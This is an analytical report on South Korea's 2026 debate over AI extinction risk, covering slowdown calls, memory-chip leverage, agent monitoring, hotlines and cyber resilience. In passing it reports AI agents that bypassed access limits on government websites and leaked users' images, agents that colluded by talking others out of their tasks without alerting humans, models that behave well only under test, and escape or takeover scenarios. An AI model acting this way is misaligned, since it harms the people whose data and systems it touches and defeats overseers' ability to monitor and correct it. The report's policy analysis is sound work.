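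The suspicion persisted into December. In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei asked the US Congress to require risk assessments, tests, evaluators based inside companies, and speed limits on AI that fully automates its own improvement. David Sacks, a co-chair of President Trump's council of science advisers, replied that Anthropic's lobbyists wanted the law to cover models trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, about a hundredth of what the leading models use. OhmyNews agreed with Sacks that this would burden start-ups, and concluded that Amodei was more likely trying to remove competitors than to protect humanity.

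The low threshold is weaker evidence of bad faith than it looks, because the European Union already uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations and Sacks was a political opponent of the law. The threshold would still matter to South Korea if other governments copied it. LG's EXAONE 4.0 is below it, but larger Korean models might exceed it.

The companies' behaviour is better evidence than their motives for judging whether South Korea should heed the call to slow down. The management consultant Ha Min-hoe wrote in his Newspim column that critics had counted more than seven new American models within ten days of that call. He found doubts about the companies' sincerity understandable, and agreed with the government that a country that is behind need not stop because the leader is talking about slowing down. South Korea's private investment in AI the previous year had been less than 1% of America's.

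A slowdown could also have lost South Korea money. Semiconductors make up about 40% of its exports. On 14 September, the first Monday after Amodei's essay, Samsung Electronics shares fell by 4.05% and SK hynix shares by 6.35%. Investors feared that slower AI development would reduce demand for data centres and the high-bandwidth memory they use. American companies would keep buying South Korea's memory chips if it slowed down alone, but they might buy fewer if everyone slowed down. The government therefore had a financial reason to be wary of an agreed slowdown in particular, though Bae and Ha do not appear to have cited it.

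### Editorials and calls for caution

Two English-language newspapers published editorials on the slowdown argument within a day of each other. The Korea Times' *Seoul must weigh in on AI risks* (2026) was the more cautious. It accurately described Amodei's proposal as a coordinated slowdown rather than a halt, and said the warnings might show an urgent need for shared safety rules. It called for South Korea to review its safeguards while still pursuing its goal of joining the top three in AI.

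The Korea Herald's *AI acceleration* (2026) said the danger had become harder to dismiss as science fiction after the break-in at Hugging Face. But it predicted that an attempt to slow AI development worldwide would fail, because too many companies and governments had reasons to continue and because software is harder to inspect than nuclear weapons. It called on governments to set enforceable rules and to start by cooperating on tests, incident reports and verification. Like Bae, it concluded that for South Korea, "slowing its own effort would turn caution into dependency".

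The Segye Ilbo columnist found the debate "hollow" from a Korean point of view, because a country has little influence over how fast the leaders in AI move unless it is one of them. The columnist still wanted South Korea to help write the rules, and noted that 20 countries, including Finland and Norway, had already issued a proposal on keeping AI under human supervision.

These are only three newspapers, and two have a partly foreign readership, so they are a weak guide to what the largest Korean-language dailies thought. But even the most cautious of the three did not ask South Korea to slow down.

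The Korea Herald did print a clearer argument for more time. In *Why AI needs more time*, McKinney and Haggard (2026) began with the break-in at Hugging Face. They pointed out that some agents had persuaded others to give up their own tasks for the group's benefit, and that none had tried to alert a human. They feared that badly aligned models were now helping to build successors that might be even harder to monitor.

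Min argued in a Seoul Shinmun column on 28 September that the world needed ways to check AI companies' promises, rather than stronger warnings. OpenAI's agents had got around access limits on government websites and posted 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users, and Australia's government learned of it only about three months later. Min thought South Korea should decide what counts as an accident, when companies must report one, and what happens if they break a safety promise. A government could do this without slowing development.

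The OhmyNews writer who had separated four meanings of "slowing AI" wrote in a second essay that they would consider slowing the improvement of language models if there were evidence that the models themselves had become too dangerous. But the writer still blamed most of the known incidents on the autonomy and access developers had given their agents, and wanted developers to take some of that back first.

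Some Koreans had wanted AI to slow down well before the extinction argument. In a 2025 essay about inequality, dependence and education, an OhmyNews contributor hoped that AI would stop evolving for a while, or evolve very slowly, to give schools and lawmakers time to adapt. The writer thought governments should act as referees between companies and the public, and should stop urging people to adopt AI under slogans about becoming an "AI power".

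### The president and parliament

President Lee Jae-myung had apparently not commented publicly on the slowdown argument by early December, but judging by his speeches, he would almost certainly oppose South Korea slowing down alone. On 22 October he described AI as an all-out contest between nations. At a data centre groundbreaking on 28 November, he said that a country one step late would be chasing others forever, while a country one step ahead could become the leader, according to Pressian's *李대통령, 동해 AIDC 착공식서 전폭 지원 약속*.

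In a more reflective message to the SBS D Forum on 5 November, where Yudkowsky was the keynote speaker, he said that protecting human choice and sovereignty while using AI efficiently was a task for everyone. He also recalled the vision he had presented to the United Nations in September of a world in which no country or person is excluded from AI's basic benefits, which is a separate issue from whether people survive the technology.

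At a Cabinet meeting on 1 December, the president wanted people to rely less on foreign AI. He warned that government and defence could suffer if foreign companies took over the market and then withdrew their services. He suggested rewarding people who often use the Korean public AI service, since their data would improve it. Bae, Kim Sung-hoon and the Korea Herald had expressed the same fear of dependence.

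Parliament does not seem to have voted on a slowdown. Its members mostly questioned the government about the frontier AI project, on which the government planned to spend about 4.7 trillion won (roughly $3.5 billion) in 2027. *배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의"* (서, 2026) reports that Bae said he had proposed the project himself. At another hearing on 23 October, he said the project had begun in April because of Mythos and called frontier AI a strategic asset the country had to secure.

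Opposition members worried mainly about waste and favouritism. Park Jeong-ha told the minister that some people feared an "AI Daejang-dong", a reference to a notorious property development scandal.

Park also asked who had decided to put so much public money into a company that might have 16 trillion won in capital, including private investment. Bae said the project was not a presidential instruction and that its structure was still undecided. Kim Jang-kyom, another opposition member, doubted that South Korea could match Mythos without even having access to it.

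Bae said that a frontier model would help the country defend itself against hacking as well as attack, and that South Korea needed one to be ready for the superintelligence that the United States and China were discussing. He believed South Korea was the only country besides those two that could build frontier AI, though he admitted that money alone would not produce a model as good as Mythos.

The project is much larger than the existing programme. Bae expected a frontier model to have between two trillion and ten trillion parameters, compared with 300 billion to one trillion for the current Korean models. By the usual rule of thumb, training a two-trillion-parameter model on 14 trillion tokens, as many as LG used for EXAONE 4.0, would take about 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above the computing threshold in the AI Basic Act. Many large models need less computation because they use only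 some of their parameters at a time. If the project succeeds, South Korea will have a model near the frontier, and its government will find it harder to argue that the country's pace makes little difference to the danger.

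## What could South Korea do about risks from AI built abroad?

South Korea's strongest influence over foreign AI comes from memory chips, because two Korean companies make about four-fifths of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that AI processors need. Cutting off companies trying to build superintelligence would be very costly, and would probably fail without American support. Other proposals in the Korean debate were to specialise in checking AI agents, to help governments warn one another about accidents, and to prepare for attacks. By November 2026 the government was developing a plan for recovering from AI-powered cyberattacks, which would help in some catastrophes but not in a pandemic or a superintelligence takeover.

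### Memory chips

Eliezer Yudkowsky, visiting Seoul in November, proposed that South Korea develop ways of tracking computing hardware so that it could help monitor work on superintelligence. He told the SBS forum that if the danger grew visibly and governments found the political will, suppliers would have to stop selling memory to anyone whose AI could lead to human extinction. According to SBS's evening briefing, he also wanted rules to keep chips inside licensed facilities.

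Yoshua Bengio had been less specific in a video message to the AI Seoul 2026 conference, which opened on 30 January. He called South Korea a leader in the hardware behind all AI progress and thought its chips could make a decisive contribution to safe AI (ZDNet Korea, 2026). He asked for binding national laws and international treaties but did not suggest withholding chips. A supplier could contribute to safety by attaching conditions to its sales or simply by selling to safety researchers, which are very different policies.

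HBM matters because an AI processor has to fetch the numbers it works on from memory. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the processor reads the parameters it needs all over again. This sets a limit on its speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / data read per token

Suppose a processor has to read 100 gigabytes from memory to generate each token. OhmyNews gives the memory bandwidth of two Huawei processors as 1.6 and 4 terabytes per second. The slower one could produce at most 16 tokens a second for a single user, and the faster one 40, however quickly they calculate. A processor can use each read to serve many users at once, but slow memory still limits its output. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is fast because manufacturers stack memory chips and place the stack right beside the processor.

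Three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The HBM figures below come from EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) and add up to 101%. The figures for DRAM, the broader class of working memory that includes HBM, come from The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026).

| Company | Country | HBM revenue, April–June 2026 | All DRAM revenue, July–September 2026 |
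|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | South Korea | 50% | 29% |
| Samsung Electronics | South Korea | 33% | 38% |
| Micron | United States | 18% | 21% |
| CXMT | China | Not listed | 9% |

Buyers cannot replace the Korean companies quickly. HBM makers work with their customers on the processor's design, packaging and testing, as Jeong Hyung-gon of the Korea Institute for International Economic Policy explained in the Segye Ilbo (정, in *젠슨 황 쇼크, 시험대 오른 K반도체*). The market researcher Counterpoint expects supply to stay tight because major new factories will not start production until 2028, according to ITHome's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元，同比大增 369% 实现超级周期* (2026). In November, people in the industry blamed a reported delay to Nvidia's next processor, Vera Rubin, on HBM shortages and problems in making circuit boards (이 (2026), in *엔비디아 루빈 공급망 '이중 병목'설…삼성·SK HBM4에 두산 기판 소재까지*).

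The main argument against a Korean slowdown was that it would barely affect anyone else. That argument does not apply to memory.

### How tracking and an embargo might work

A tracking system could start with fairly simple records, though SBS did not report a technical design. The manufacturer would give each memory stack a serial number and register the buyer, and the packaging company would record which processor it was packaged with. The processor would have to answer coded messages from servers at known locations. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a message and its reply take no more than two milliseconds in total, the processor must be within 300 kilometres of the server. Inspectors could also visit data centres to check the serial numbers.

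This would partly answer the SBS journalist who thought AI development was too easy to hide. Although programmers can work anywhere, training a frontier model takes thousands of processors and a lot of electricity, which are harder to hide.

Smugglers have already found a way around the US restrictions on exporting advanced high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China, in place since late 2024. SBS's *한국산 HBM 빼돌리는 중국 업자 "이건 애국"…수법은?*, citing the American website The Information, reports that smugglers package Korean HBM with a cheap server processor. The package passes because the rules are based on the processor's computing power. In China, technicians melt the solder, remove the memory and throw the processor away. A tracking device in the processor would be thrown away too, so stopping this would require giving the memory its own identity, which other processors would check before using it.

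By May 2026, Korean customs had found about $560 million in trade violations, roughly a third of them involving strategic goods such as chips, according to iXBT's *The Information раскрыло схему контрабанды запрещённых HBM-микросхем в Китай* (2026). A stack of HBM3E, an advanced type of memory, sells for about $4,000 in China, and an AI processor needs six to eight stacks. If that whole third had been HBM3E at the Chinese price, it would have supplied roughly 6,000 to 8,000 processors, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek has announced plans to install 160,000 Huawei processors in one data centre. The customs figure includes only detected violations, but leaks on this scale would not make controls useless.

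Under an embargo, AI companies would also keep the processors they already own. If a company would otherwise have doubled its computing power every year, a complete embargo would leave it with half as much as planned after one year and a quarter after two. It could still improve its software. The embargo would therefore give governments more time, and its value would depend on how they used it.

### What an embargo would cost

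Samsung earned $72.8 billion from DRAM in the third quarter of 2026 and SK hynix earned $55.3 billion (박, 2026, *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*). Only part of this came from HBM, and the companies could switch some HBM production lines to ordinary memory. But North American cloud companies have also driven up demand for ordinary memory, so an embargo that stopped them building data centres would reduce those sales too. Michael Bhaskar, a strategist at Microsoft AI, told a Seoul forum organised by the Kyunghyang Shinmun that much of the industry's roughly $1 trillion investment in data centres would go to Korean HBM makers. In the same lecture, he said that superintelligence might arrive as early as next year and could be a fatal security crisis for humanity.

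The political cost might be even higher. Yudkowsky's warning applies to American developers as much as Chinese ones, so South Korea might have to cut off companies in the country that guarantees its security. Washington is already putting pressure on Korean chipmakers:

- In November the US Trade Representative proposed tariffs that would bring the total rate on Korean goods to 15%, with a possible rise to 25% if talks did not ease fears that South Korea would produce too many chips (The Korea Times' *President defends state backing for chip industry against US tariff scheme* (2026)).
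- The US Commerce Department held up permits for equipment that SK hynix needs at its factory in Dalian, China (Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. push to tighten chip restrictions on China*).
- Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would make tracking technology compulsory for advanced chips, and the MATCH Act, which would tighten limits on allies' exports of chipmaking equipment to China.

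The United States has threatened tariffs over a possible surplus of chips, so it would be very unlikely to accept a deliberate shortage. But it might welcome Korean tracking technology, which would help it enforce its own rules against China.

South Korea might do better with partners. The Netherlands, home to the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, opposes the MATCH Act, a US bill to control exports of chipmaking equipment to China. At a meeting on 30 November, Germany, France and other EU countries backed the Dutch position (이 (2026), in *EU, 美 대중 반도체 장비 수출 통제 'MATCH 법안'에 공동 반발*). They were resisting export controls, which Yudkowsky wants, but the case shows that a small country with a vital technology can find allies.

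An embargo would also encourage rivals. Micron could keep selling unless the US government stopped it. CXMT planned to move 20% of its DRAM capacity to HBM in 2026, and Huawei has designed its own HBM. Software can reduce the need for fast memory as well. If engineers store each parameter in four bits instead of eight, the processor reads half as much data per token.

Jeong's study of Chinese customs data suggests that export controls may have limited effect. He found that between 2019–2021 and 2023–2025, the American share of China's imports of certain chipmaking equipment fell from 18.6% to 8.5%, but the value of the American imports dropped by only 2.4%. China's total imports of this equipment must therefore have more than doubled despite the controls, as buyers turned to the Netherlands, Singapore and Malaysia.

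No Korean chipmaker or minister appears to have replied publicly to Yudkowsky. The closest SK hynix came was a statement about smuggling, in which it said that it followed American and Korean export controls and had not supplied Huawei since 2020. According to SBS, Cho Jeong-sik, the Speaker of the National Assembly, used the forum to promise laws on AI ethics and data sovereignty, along with protection from deepfakes and biased algorithms. The floor leaders of the two main parties spoke there about human judgement and responsibility.

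The government's National AI Strategy Council instead wants South Korea to become an "irreplaceable" country in the AI supply chain (박 (2026), in *국가AI전략위 2기, 기술·의제 등 글로벌 AI 핵심 공급망 박차*). Jeong also wants to strengthen the country's lead in HBM, but to win more customers rather than restrain them. Being irreplaceable would make an embargo powerful, but even threatening one would give buyers a reason to find replacements. Developing tracking technology is more realistic for now. An embargo makes sense only to enforce an international agreement, and none exists.

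### "Brake technology"

The management consultant Ha Min-hoe proposed in his October column for Newspim that South Korea specialise in "brake technology", meaning ways of checking and controlling AI agents. He thought South Korea could lead in this field, despite being behind in frontier models, because no other country led it yet. The Future of Life Institute had graded nine leading AI companies on safety that summer, and the highest grade was C+. Britain is arguably ahead in testing models before release, but South Korea has more room to lead in evaluating agents while they work, which Ha emphasised.

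Monitoring an AI agent's real work could reveal dangerous behaviour that laboratory tests miss. Suppose an agent does something dangerous about once in every 100,000 tasks. A laboratory test of 1,000 tasks would have only about a 1% chance of catching it. If customers gave the agent a million tasks a day, the behaviour would occur about ten times a day, and people examining the logs could find it quickly. Monitoring also helps with models that behave well only when they recognise a test.

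A kill switch, which Ha compares to a circuit breaker, could shut down an AI in an emergency. It works while the AI runs on its developer's servers, but it is much less useful in the cases where people would need it most, when anyone can download the model or its agents have spread to other systems.

Ha wanted the government to use only agents that had passed a safety check. This would give Korean testing companies their first customers and reduce the need to regulate private business. It would also give foreign developers a reason to submit to Korean tests, though they might decide that contracts in such a small market were not worth it. A buyer can set conditions only for products on sale, so procurement rules would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which began in an internal test.

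Ha's proposal for near-miss reporting has the same limitation, because reports required under Korean law would mostly cover cases from South Korea. It would at least fit the government's approach to legislation. On 6 November the Council told ministries to consider amending the AI Basic Act or other existing laws before writing new ones (박, 2026, *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설*). Legislators had proposed 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's four years, so a short amendment probably has a better chance than another new law.

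### Diplomacy and the hotline

Korean tests and purchasing rules cannot cover every AI accident abroad, so South Korea would need other governments to tell it about the rest. Lee Jae-min, a law professor at Seoul National University, welcomed the AI hotline that the United States and China agreed at their 24 September summit to create as a useful start. In his column for the Korea JoongAng Daily, he argued that worldwide regulation could take years and that an emergency channel might be the most that rival governments could accept for now. He hoped the hotline would grow into a broader system of notifications, warnings and coordinated responses.

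Lee acknowledged that the two governments had not settled which incidents would trigger a call or what information they would exchange. A more basic problem is that a government can pass on only what it knows. Australia waited three months to learn about OpenAI's agents, and a hotline that included Australia would have shortened that wait only if the company had told Washington promptly.

A prompt call might keep one government from mistaking a runaway agent's attack for an act of war by the other, which would be extremely valuable between nuclear powers. But the call would come after something had gone wrong, and somebody would still have to stop the agent.

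Lee did not say what South Korea should contribute. The hotline is bilateral, so Seoul has no assurance of a warning even if an escaped agent is heading for Korean networks. Its clearest interest is in a wider system that includes the countries an accident might affect. South Korea could help write the rules for such a system without building a frontier model. The rules would define what counts as a serious incident, how soon a company must report it, and what the report must contain, such as which model was involved and whether it is still running. Ministers at the Seoul summit had already agreed on a description of AI that evades human oversight, which would be a reasonable starting point.

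South Korea would find it harder to act as a neutral go-between. The Korea JoongAng Daily reported that the country had joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI and chip supply chains, but declined an invitation to send senior officials to China's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July. Bengio thought Seoul could become a hub for global cooperation on AI because of its universities and industrial research. Seoul would also need Beijing's trust to play that role.

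### Preparing for cyberattacks

On 12 November the National AI Strategy Council launched a task force on cyber resilience, the ability to keep essential services running during an attack or failure and to repair the damage afterwards. The Council reasoned that AI is making attacks more automated and sophisticated, so defenders cannot expect to block them all. It was concerned about power grids, telecommunications, finance and AI data centres, as well as everyday facilities such as cold storage.

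Lee Won-tae, a distinguished professor at Kookmin University, leads the task force, which has 11 civilian members and works with several ministries and the National Intelligence Service. It has until the end of March 2027 to produce a national strategy and a plan for carrying it out in 2027 and 2028. ZDNet Korea reported that this work should include at least ten main tasks, 20 points for checking an organisation's weaknesses, and designs for two pilot projects. The task force will also consider help for small businesses and local facilities, including finding weaknesses and rehearsing a recovery.

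Its most relevant assignment for catastrophic risk is to write at least three scenarios in which several systems fail together. Suppose restarting a power grid takes six hours and engineers need their mobile phones to do it, but the phone masts have batteries for only four hours. Each recovery plan may look adequate alone, but together they fail. An attacker with many AI agents could cause such combined failures deliberately.

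The task force builds on earlier measures. In February, Lee Won-tae presented a plan to let ethical hackers look for flaws all year instead of relying on annual inspections. The plan would begin with five pilot schemes and later become law, according to ZDNet Korea, and participating organisations could be favoured in public procurement and face lower fines after a data breach. Since 1 October, a committee of 13 experts has been able to approve an investigation of a serious breach even if the company has not reported it. Money Today's *AI 사이버 공격 막을 'K-어벤져스' 모았다…과기정통부, 침해사고 조사위 출범* (2026) adds that in May the science ministry was leaning towards joining an OpenAI programme that gives trusted defenders access to its cyber tools.

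This approach has a major practical advantage. South Korea can repair its own networks without permission from Washington or Beijing, and the repairs are useful whether the attacker is a criminal, a state or an agent that has escaped from a laboratory. How much they would help depends on the catastrophe:

| Scenario | What the task force's work would do |
|---|---|
| Criminals or a hostile state use AI to shut down power, payments or hospital computers | Limit the damage and speed up recovery |
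| Escaped agents attack many Korean systems at once | Help to restore services, but not stop the agents at their source |
| Someone uses AI to make and release a pathogen | Keep hospital computers running, but not prevent or treat the disease |
| A superintelligence tries to take permanent control | Very little, because recovery depends on people still being in charge |

Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea launches task force against AI-powered cyberattacks* describes the planned strategy as one for "the age of superintelligence". The work so far is more modest. It is based on the assumptions that an attack ends, that clean backups exist, and that engineers can repair a weakness before the attacker returns. These are reasonable for most hackers, but an AI that kept looking for new ways in might attack again before the engineers had finished.

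## Why was extinction risk a minor subject for so long?

Extinction risk was probably a minor subject in South Korea because the warnings came from abroad, no accident had yet made them concrete, and few Koreans specialised in the problem. The evidence that Koreans discussed AI as a race between countries is stronger, but this better explains how officials responded to the warnings than why so few people discussed them. Martial law came too late to be the main cause, and surveys contradict the idea that Koreans were unafraid of AI.

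Most of the proposed causes were as strong in October 2026 as in 2024. They can help to explain why extinction risk was a minor subject for so long, but they cannot by themselves explain why it then reached the headlines.

| Explanation | What the evidence supports | What remains conjecture | Could it explain September 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A national race | Officials and journalists mostly discussed AI as an industry and a contest | That this kept extinction out of the news | No, because talk of the race continued |
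| Nearer harms | Deepfakes, lost jobs and leaked data had real victims | That they used up the available attention | No, because people still worried about them |
| Few specialists | Early coverage rarely included Korean views on extinction | That more specialists would have changed this | No, because there was no sudden increase in specialists |
| Foreign news | Coverage followed events in America | That Koreans cared less because the companies were foreign | Partly, because the American news changed |
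| Martial law | A political crisis lasted from December 2024 to June 2025 | That it displaced extinction | No |
| Attitudes and North Korea | Most Koreans felt some fear of AI | That culture or the nuclear threat dulled their concern | No |

### What surveys measured

The most useful Korean survey comes from the polling company Hankook Research, which questioned 1,000 adults each time. Its *2025년 인공지능 인식조사* (2025) asked how strongly people felt various emotions about recent advances in AI. In June 2025, 60% felt fear and 79% felt hopeful. Half thought South Korea was not well prepared to deal with problems caused by AI. The results tables list no questions about extinction or loss of control, and polls published since September 2026 have not filled this gap. A survey by SBS and Seoul National University found widespread worry about deepfakes and false information, but SBS reported no result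 on extinction. It did report that more people trusted AI than parliament, the courts or the government to judge social and political questions. Chae reported in November that 58.8% of people in a telephone poll sympathised with calls to introduce AI judges. In a survey of 2,067 people described in The Korea Times' *AI transition to benefit Korean economy* (2026), 71.1% expected AI to widen the gap in wealth and pay, but the interviews took place over a year, so the results mix answers from before and after September.

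Hankook Research's repeated questions are the best evidence of change:

| Opinion | April 2023 | June 2024 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feels fear about advances in AI | 58% | 61% | 60% |
| AI will be a new engine of growth for the Korean economy | 77% | 74% | 81% |
| AI will make invasion of privacy a bigger problem | 72% | 71% | 77% |
| South Korea is poorly prepared for problems caused by AI | 57% | 60% | 50% |

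Fear hardly changed between the April 2023 poll, taken after the pause letter but before the extinction statement, and the June 2024 poll, taken five weeks after the Seoul summit. Either the warnings did not reach most people, or they did not make people more afraid. Only 1,000 of the 35,245 people invited in 2025 completed the survey, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI.

People can also fear something without treating it as a priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported on a poll of 3,008 registered American voters that ended on 3 June 2026. In the poll, 27% thought that AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction but did not name AI, which leaves about 2% who expected extinction and named it. Roughly one in fourteen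 of those who expected extinction therefore treated AI as a priority, which is hardly more than the share among other voters.

Extinction was therefore a minor political issue in the United States too, three months before Coxon resigned. When Axios reported in September that the extinction debate had broken "containment", it was describing a change in America. Some of the silence in South Korea may therefore not have had causes specific to the country.

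### A national race

If people think of AI as a race, they mostly want to know who is ahead. Journalists report on investment, chips and new models, and officials worry that caution will leave the country behind. Extinction fits badly into this coverage because no country would win. If this explanation is right, we would expect business to dominate AI news, officials to answer safety questions with plans for industry, and extinction to get more attention only when interest in the race weakens.

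Business dominated Kim and Jung's large sample of articles. At the Seoul summit, the Korean science minister talked about low-power chips, while his British counterpart talked about dangerous models. The public also hoped for economic gains. In a 2025 Hankook Research survey about six possible effects of AI, growth for the Korean economy received the most agreement.

But interest in the AI race did not weaken in September 2026, when extinction was in the headlines. Bae and the president both kept describing AI as a contest. The race even gave journalists a Korean angle on the extinction story, because they could ask whether South Korea should slow down too.

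American opinion also shows that people can care about both competition and safety. Quinnipiac University polled 1,202 American adults from 24 to 27 September. According to SBS's *미국인 81% "AI 혁신보다 안전"…안전기준 의무화 지지*, 69% thought it was important to stay ahead of China, and 77% wanted AI development to slow down or stop. These add up to 146%, so at least 46% held both opinions. The poll did not show which they would choose if the two conflicted.

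The European Union is also trying to catch up with the United States. It has almost no frontier developers apart from France's Mistral, and it was preparing to invest more. But Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, joined the calls for a pause, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian news report. The Ukrainian site IRTAFax described her position more cautiously, as support for careful development of the most powerful models. On either account, she responded to the warnings quite differently from Bae, who also wanted to catch up.

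The effect of the race on the news is harder to establish. A researcher could test it by comparing how the Chosun Ilbo and the Hankyoreh covered the extinction statement of May 2023. The Chosun Ilbo wrote more about growth and competitiveness, so it should have given extinction less space. If both papers gave it about the same space, the race would be a weaker explanation.

### Nearer harms

In August 2024, Korean journalists exposed networks of Telegram chat rooms in which users shared fake sexual images of women and girls they knew, including classmates and teachers. Many of the suspects were teenagers. In September, parliament made it a crime to possess or watch such material.

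A deepfake scandal could easily displace coverage of extinction risk. Newspapers have limited space, and deepfakes, unlike an uncontrolled superintelligence, had victims whom reporters could interview and offenders whom the police could arrest.

The timing suggests that the deepfake crisis was not the main cause. The articles Kim and Jung studied end on 30 June 2024, almost two months before the scandal, and extinction was not a leading subject in them. Worry about privacy rose from 71% to 77% in the following year, as one would expect after the crisis, but a huge leak of SK Telecom customers' data in April 2025 may have contributed as much. Fear of AI stayed almost the same over that year, so the evidence does not suggest that concern about one danger replaced concern about others.

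A September 2026 lecture by Kim Myung-joo, director of the Korean AISI, is a small example of how nearer harms can take precedence over extinction risk. According to the Financial News, Kim cited Hinton's view that AI would bring humanity greater benefits than any earlier technology, and that people should spend twice those benefits on dealing with its side effects. A listener could have left without learning that Hinton also thought AI might kill everyone.

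#### The civic case

Civic groups had good reasons to begin with people whom AI had already harmed. Chang Yeo-kyung, the executive director of the Digital Justice Network, explained her approach at a workshop in Seoul in November 2025. *Shaping AI*, Soyoung Choi's report on the workshop for the Goethe-Institut, describes Chang's examples: call-centre workers who lost their jobs to AI, and students and teachers depicted in pornographic deepfakes.

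Chang drew on the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights to argue that anyone affected by AI has rights, and that governments and companies should have a legal duty to respect them. In practice, victims struggle to find out who is responsible. If a self-driving car mistakes a white truck for a cloud and crashes, the cause might be the driver, the sensors, the algorithm or the training data. Responsibility is also divided among the company that built the model, the business that bought it and the person who used it. Each can blame the others, and the victim has to prove the case.

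Chang thought the AI Basic Act did too little about this. It does not explicitly ban biometric surveillance or emotion recognition, and it exempts AI for defence and national security. She wanted companies to assess an AI system's effects on human rights before releasing it and to disclose their data. She also wanted the law to give people harmed by AI a way to complain and to demand an explanation.

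Choi's account does not mention extinction, so Chang may not have been arguing against people who worry about it. Her examples still make a strong case for putting nearer harms first. Those harms are certain, their victims need help now, and lawmakers know roughly which rules would help. Extinction may never happen, and nobody agrees on how to prevent it.

At the same workshop, Kwon Yubeen of Seoul National University discussed Iruda, a Korean chatbot trained on people's KakaoTalk messages. Its makers withdrew it after complaints about privacy and hate speech, then relaunched the technology in a more acceptable form. Kwon argued that people might have to stop developing a technology if it damaged relationships between people and other living things. Some Korean critics were therefore willing to consider halting AI development for reasons unrelated to extinction.

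#### Can the two concerns share remedies?

Someone who worries about extinction could accept most of Chang's proposals. Many of them would also help prevent a catastrophe, though they were designed for other problems.

| Proposal or criticism | How it could help against catastrophic risk | Where it would fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Assess systems before release | Evaluators could also test whether a model helps with weapons or evades monitoring | An accident could happen during an internal test, as it did at OpenAI |
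| Disclose data | Outsiders could look for dangerous biological material in it | Data alone does not show how a model will behave |
| Give people a way to complain | Reports could reveal agents that exceed their instructions | Complaints come after the harm |
| Make companies responsible for harm | They would have more reason to be careful | Nobody could claim compensation after extinction |
| End the exemption for defence | The law would cover some of the most dangerous uses | It would not bind foreign armies |

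Suppose a company wants to release an agent that can use email and write programs. Testers would check whether it might expose someone's medical records as part of a human rights assessment, and whether it might break into another company's network as part of a catastrophic risk assessment. The same testers could use the same logs for both, so doing both assessments would cost much less than twice as much as doing one.

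The two concerns still call for different policies. A ban on emotion recognition would protect workers from intrusive employers but do almost nothing about superintelligence. Limiting training computation might delay superintelligence, but a student could still be humiliated by a classmate using a small image generator. Lawmakers with little time would have to choose between such measures.

The public's capacity for worry does not seem to be so strictly limited, and people can worry more about nearer harms without treating extinction as a minor concern. In one poll, 73% thought future AI could pose an existential threat to humanity. Commenting on the poll, Brian O'Neill, an associate dean at Quinnipiac, said that many Americans worried about future AI threatening humans but worried much more about people using AI to harm others.

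### Few Korean specialists

A foreign warning is more likely to be debated in South Korea if someone there works on the subject full-time. Specialists can explain a new paper to journalists, give lawmakers proposals and keep discussing the subject after the foreign press has stopped covering it.

Nobody seems to have published a count of Korean organisations working on existential risk. The following Korean organisations work on AI safety or on protecting people's rights from AI:

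- the Korean AISI;
- the Software Policy & Research Institute, which has surveyed AI risks;
- Choi Dae-sun's AI safety research centre at Soongsil University;
- Naver's AI Safety Center;
- AIM Intelligence, an AI security company;
- ThinkforBL, which checks whether AI is trustworthy;
- the Digital Justice Network, which campaigns on human rights.

None of these seven has preventing human extinction as its main purpose. No Korean student group, campaign or foundation devoted to existential risk seems to have taken a visible part in the debate. Such groups may still exist, because a university reading group or the Korean members of an international campaign could easily go unnoticed. Individual academics such as Kim Dae-shik took the subject seriously, but it was not their main job.

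The shortage of Korean specialists fits the early coverage, since many articles about extinction quoted no Koreans. But it cannot explain the change in September 2026. South Korea did not gain a large group of specialists that month, yet journalists found enough to write about by quoting foreign researchers and interviewing Korean AI professors and company heads.

The lack of organisations may also have been a result of low public interest, because a new group focused on extinction would have had trouble finding members and money. Choi gives a broader reason in her introduction, describing civil society as "stunted" by South Korea's history of state-controlled development. This might explain a general shortage of campaign groups, but not why the existing groups chose other subjects. The Digital Justice Network, for example, had enough staff and knowledge to criticise the AI Basic Act in detail.

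The workshop, held five weeks after the superintelligence statement of October 2025, shows what those other subjects were. Its organisers asked how to make AI fair, how to involve the public, and who controls AI. By control, they meant the power of global technology companies and local innovators, and South Korea's digital sovereignty. An alignment researcher asking about control might have meant whether anyone could control AI at all.

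### Foreign news about foreign companies

Extinction risk may have seemed like a foreign concern to South Koreans because most of the people warning about it worked in America, Britain or Canada, and the companies they criticised were mainly American. Korean journalists could translate wire stories about the warnings without considering what they meant for South Korea. If this explanation is right, Korean coverage should rise after important foreign news and then fall again, with few independent Korean stories in between.

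The articles about the 2023 extinction statement, Yampolskiy's estimate and the superintelligence statement mostly fit this pattern, as does much of the September 2026 coverage. The title of an ETNews opinion column of 27 September treated whether a slowdown was necessary and feasible as a serious question, but the column opened by placing the argument in Silicon Valley and Washington.

Korean journalists reported foreign fears in more detail than Korean ones. SBS's *미국인 63%는 AI가 인류 멸망시킬 가능성 우려* covered a poll of 2,064 American adults for the news site Politico. In the poll, 17% thought it was almost certain that AI would destroy humanity, 20% saw a serious risk and 26% a moderate one. SBS added these together for its headline that 63% of Americans worried about extinction. Two weeks later it also covered the Quinnipiac poll. SBS reported what Democrats and Republicans thought about extinction,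 but not what Koreans thought.

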